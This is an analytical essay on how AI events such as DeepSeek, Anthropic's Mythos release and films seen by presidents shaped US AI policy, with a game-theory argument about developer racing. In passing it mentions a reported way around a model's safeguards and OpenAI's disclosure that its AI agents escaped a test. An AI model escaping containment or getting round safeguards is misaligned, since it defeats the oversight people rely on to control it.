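When DeepSeek's cheap model sent Nvidia's shares down 17% in January 2025, policymakers again talked of a Sputnik moment, according to American Affairs, which considers DeepSeek's technical advances overstated. Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. He had already signed an order to remove barriers to AI development four days before the crash, so the panic didn't cause that change of direction, though it gave supporters a new argument for it. The clearest direct responses were narrower restrictions on the DeepSeek app, which Italy's data protection authority blocked and Australia banned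 from government devices.

### Mythos and the debate over reviewing models

The announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model is the strongest case of an AI event changing policy, because the government reversed its position within weeks. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that would leave American AI companies largely unregulated (GZERO Media, *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, 2026). On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use such a model against banks or hospitals, so Anthropic shared it only with selected organizations, which could repair their systems first.

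Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks. Officials then met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which was a sudden change in the government's relationship with the company. In March, the Defense Secretary had labeled Anthropic a national security risk because it refused to allow some military uses of its AI, according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026).

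The officials had good evidence that the model was powerful. Bailey reports that the Firefox browser team used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. But GZERO Media noted that few people had seen the model, and that even the main civilian cybersecurity agency did not have access.

The White House soon asked Anthropic not to give more companies access, though no law allowed it to require this. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calling this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

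On May 5, Politico reported that officials were circulating a 16-page draft order that included a pre-release review of the most capable AI systems. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that companies should have to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug." That evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, retreated from the idea and promised to empower innovators instead of bureaucracy.

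Bailey points out that government testing of models had already begun under the Biden order that Trump revoked. In the same week as Hassett's remark, CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kingdon's theory describes this well, because the proposal already existed and Mythos gave officials a reason to return to it.

Trump signed a compromise order on June 2. Under it, companies could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order did not authorize mandatory licensing.

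### The June directive

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model that was already on sale. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, said the weakness was narrow and that other models on the market posed the same risks.

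*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the government also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. The government lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes the terms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced: Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

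The ban on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, but these commitments continued. Rinehart therefore thinks companies' freedom to release models is only nominal, since they now have to satisfy standards that officials set in secret. No new law requires them to do so, however, and a later president could drop the arrangement.

The directive looks more like an overreaction than the earlier steps do. The evidence about Mythos justified giving defenders time to repair their software, but the directive also cut off defenders, including allied governments using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Ball called the directive "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen limits on selling advanced chips to China. If the government had evidence that the weakness was unusually dangerous, it did not publish it.

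People who publicize a danger can't control how officials respond. On June 10, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of what powerful AI could do and asked for mandatory testing by outside experts. Two days later, officials instead imposed an export ban on Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the ban on Amodei's "fear mongering."

### The president's shift in the fall

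On September 14, President Trump was still calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner.

This change is hard to attribute to Mythos. It came six months after Anthropic unveiled the model, and in those months OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test, and AI companies called for slower development. Public opinion is not an obvious cause either, since answers barely changed when pollsters asked the same question before and after that news.

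The shift was also limited. In early November, Reuters reported that Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." A task force shows that the president was paying attention to AI risk, but it doesn't restrict what companies may do.

### Two films and two presidents

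A film can provide the personal experience that Kingdon thought might move a policymaker. In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked the country's top general, John Vessey, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey answered that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar.

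In 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, then deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden wasn't already concerned, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed the executive order on AI that October.

The evidence about Reagan is stronger because the film led to a specific question and an official answer. But Kaplan also describes an engineer's 1967 warning about the same weakness, so experts had understood the problem for years. The government may have acted sooner because of Reagan, or it may have been about to act anyway.

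The story about Biden is one aide's anecdote. The White House said in July 2023, the month the film opened, that it was already developing an executive order. The film might have made Biden more eager to finish it, but he had also seen fake AI images of himself and heard cloned voices. Both stories are also easy to retell, which helps explain why people know them better than the years of staff work behind the two documents.

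### Needed attention or hurried rules?

Supporters of event-driven policy can point out that warnings alone often fail to prompt action. Researchers said for years that AI models would become relevant to national security, but legislators did little. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that after Mythos, even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who dismisses most warnings about AI, conceded that its cyber risks were "more on the real side". If officials had been neglecting a real danger, their sudden alarm brought them closer to the right level of concern.

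Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that alarmed officials with no tests or standards ready may have to either crack down or accept the risk. Officials may also regulate only the dangers they happen to hear about. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model might then keep quiet, having seen what happened to Anthropic.

A response that works for one event may not work for the next. A few weeks' warning may have been enough for companies to fix their software after Mythos. If AI made it easier to create biological weapons, a few weeks would not be enough to develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want the government to build expertise before the next event.

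*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that even a limited AI disaster might not slow the race between developers. In its model, a catastrophe hurts the winner and loser of the race equally, so fear of a catastrophe doesn't make winning less attractive.

For example, suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth nothing, and whichever company wins has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that does 20 worth of harm to everyone. On average the winner gets 8 and the loser gets −2, a difference of 10. If both companies conclude from a frightening accident that a catastrophe would do 100 worth of harm, the winner gets 0 and the loser −10. The difference is still 10, so each has as much reason to race as before. A company that thinks its own AI has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while its rival's has a 10% chance, has more reason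 to race after the accident, because the difference rises from 11 to 15.

But the same numbers show how an accident could help governments by making companies willing to accept a binding agreement, even if neither would slow down alone. Before the accident, two evenly matched companies could each expect to gain 3 from racing. After it, each could expect to lose 5, so both would be better off if someone stopped the race. The model also predicts that a warning will work if it leads governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

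### The events that history leaves out

AlphaGo, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mythos are famous partly because people connect them with what governments did next. Histories tend to leave out model releases that officials ignored. According to *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), the privacy specialist Simon MacDougall told a conference that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to new rules. Timing, public pressure and the way several shocks combine also matter.

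Memorable AI events are so frequent that a new AI policy is very likely to follow one by coincidence. If these events happened at random, four times a year on average, and had no effect on governments, a new policy would still have an 86% chance of following at least one within six months. If every policy were a response to an event in the previous six months, the chance would be 100%. A famous event shortly before a policy is therefore only weak evidence that events cause policies, since it is only about 1.2 times as likely if they do as if they don't.

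Draft documents and officials' accounts are better evidence that an event led to government action than the order of events is. By this measure, the case for Mythos is the strongest of the four. The White House had published the opposite policy 18 days before Anthropic's announcement, and officials openly discussed the danger from such models while they were changing the policy.

As with market panics, researchers would have to choose the events without knowing what followed. DeLeo and colleagues did something similar for infectious diseases, comparing the number of cases with the number of newspaper stories and Congressional Record entries in every quarter from 1995 to 2020. Their data therefore included quiet periods as well as famous outbreaks. A study of AI could start with every major model release and serious accident since 2016, then count the laws and orders that governments proposed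 in the six months before and after each one.
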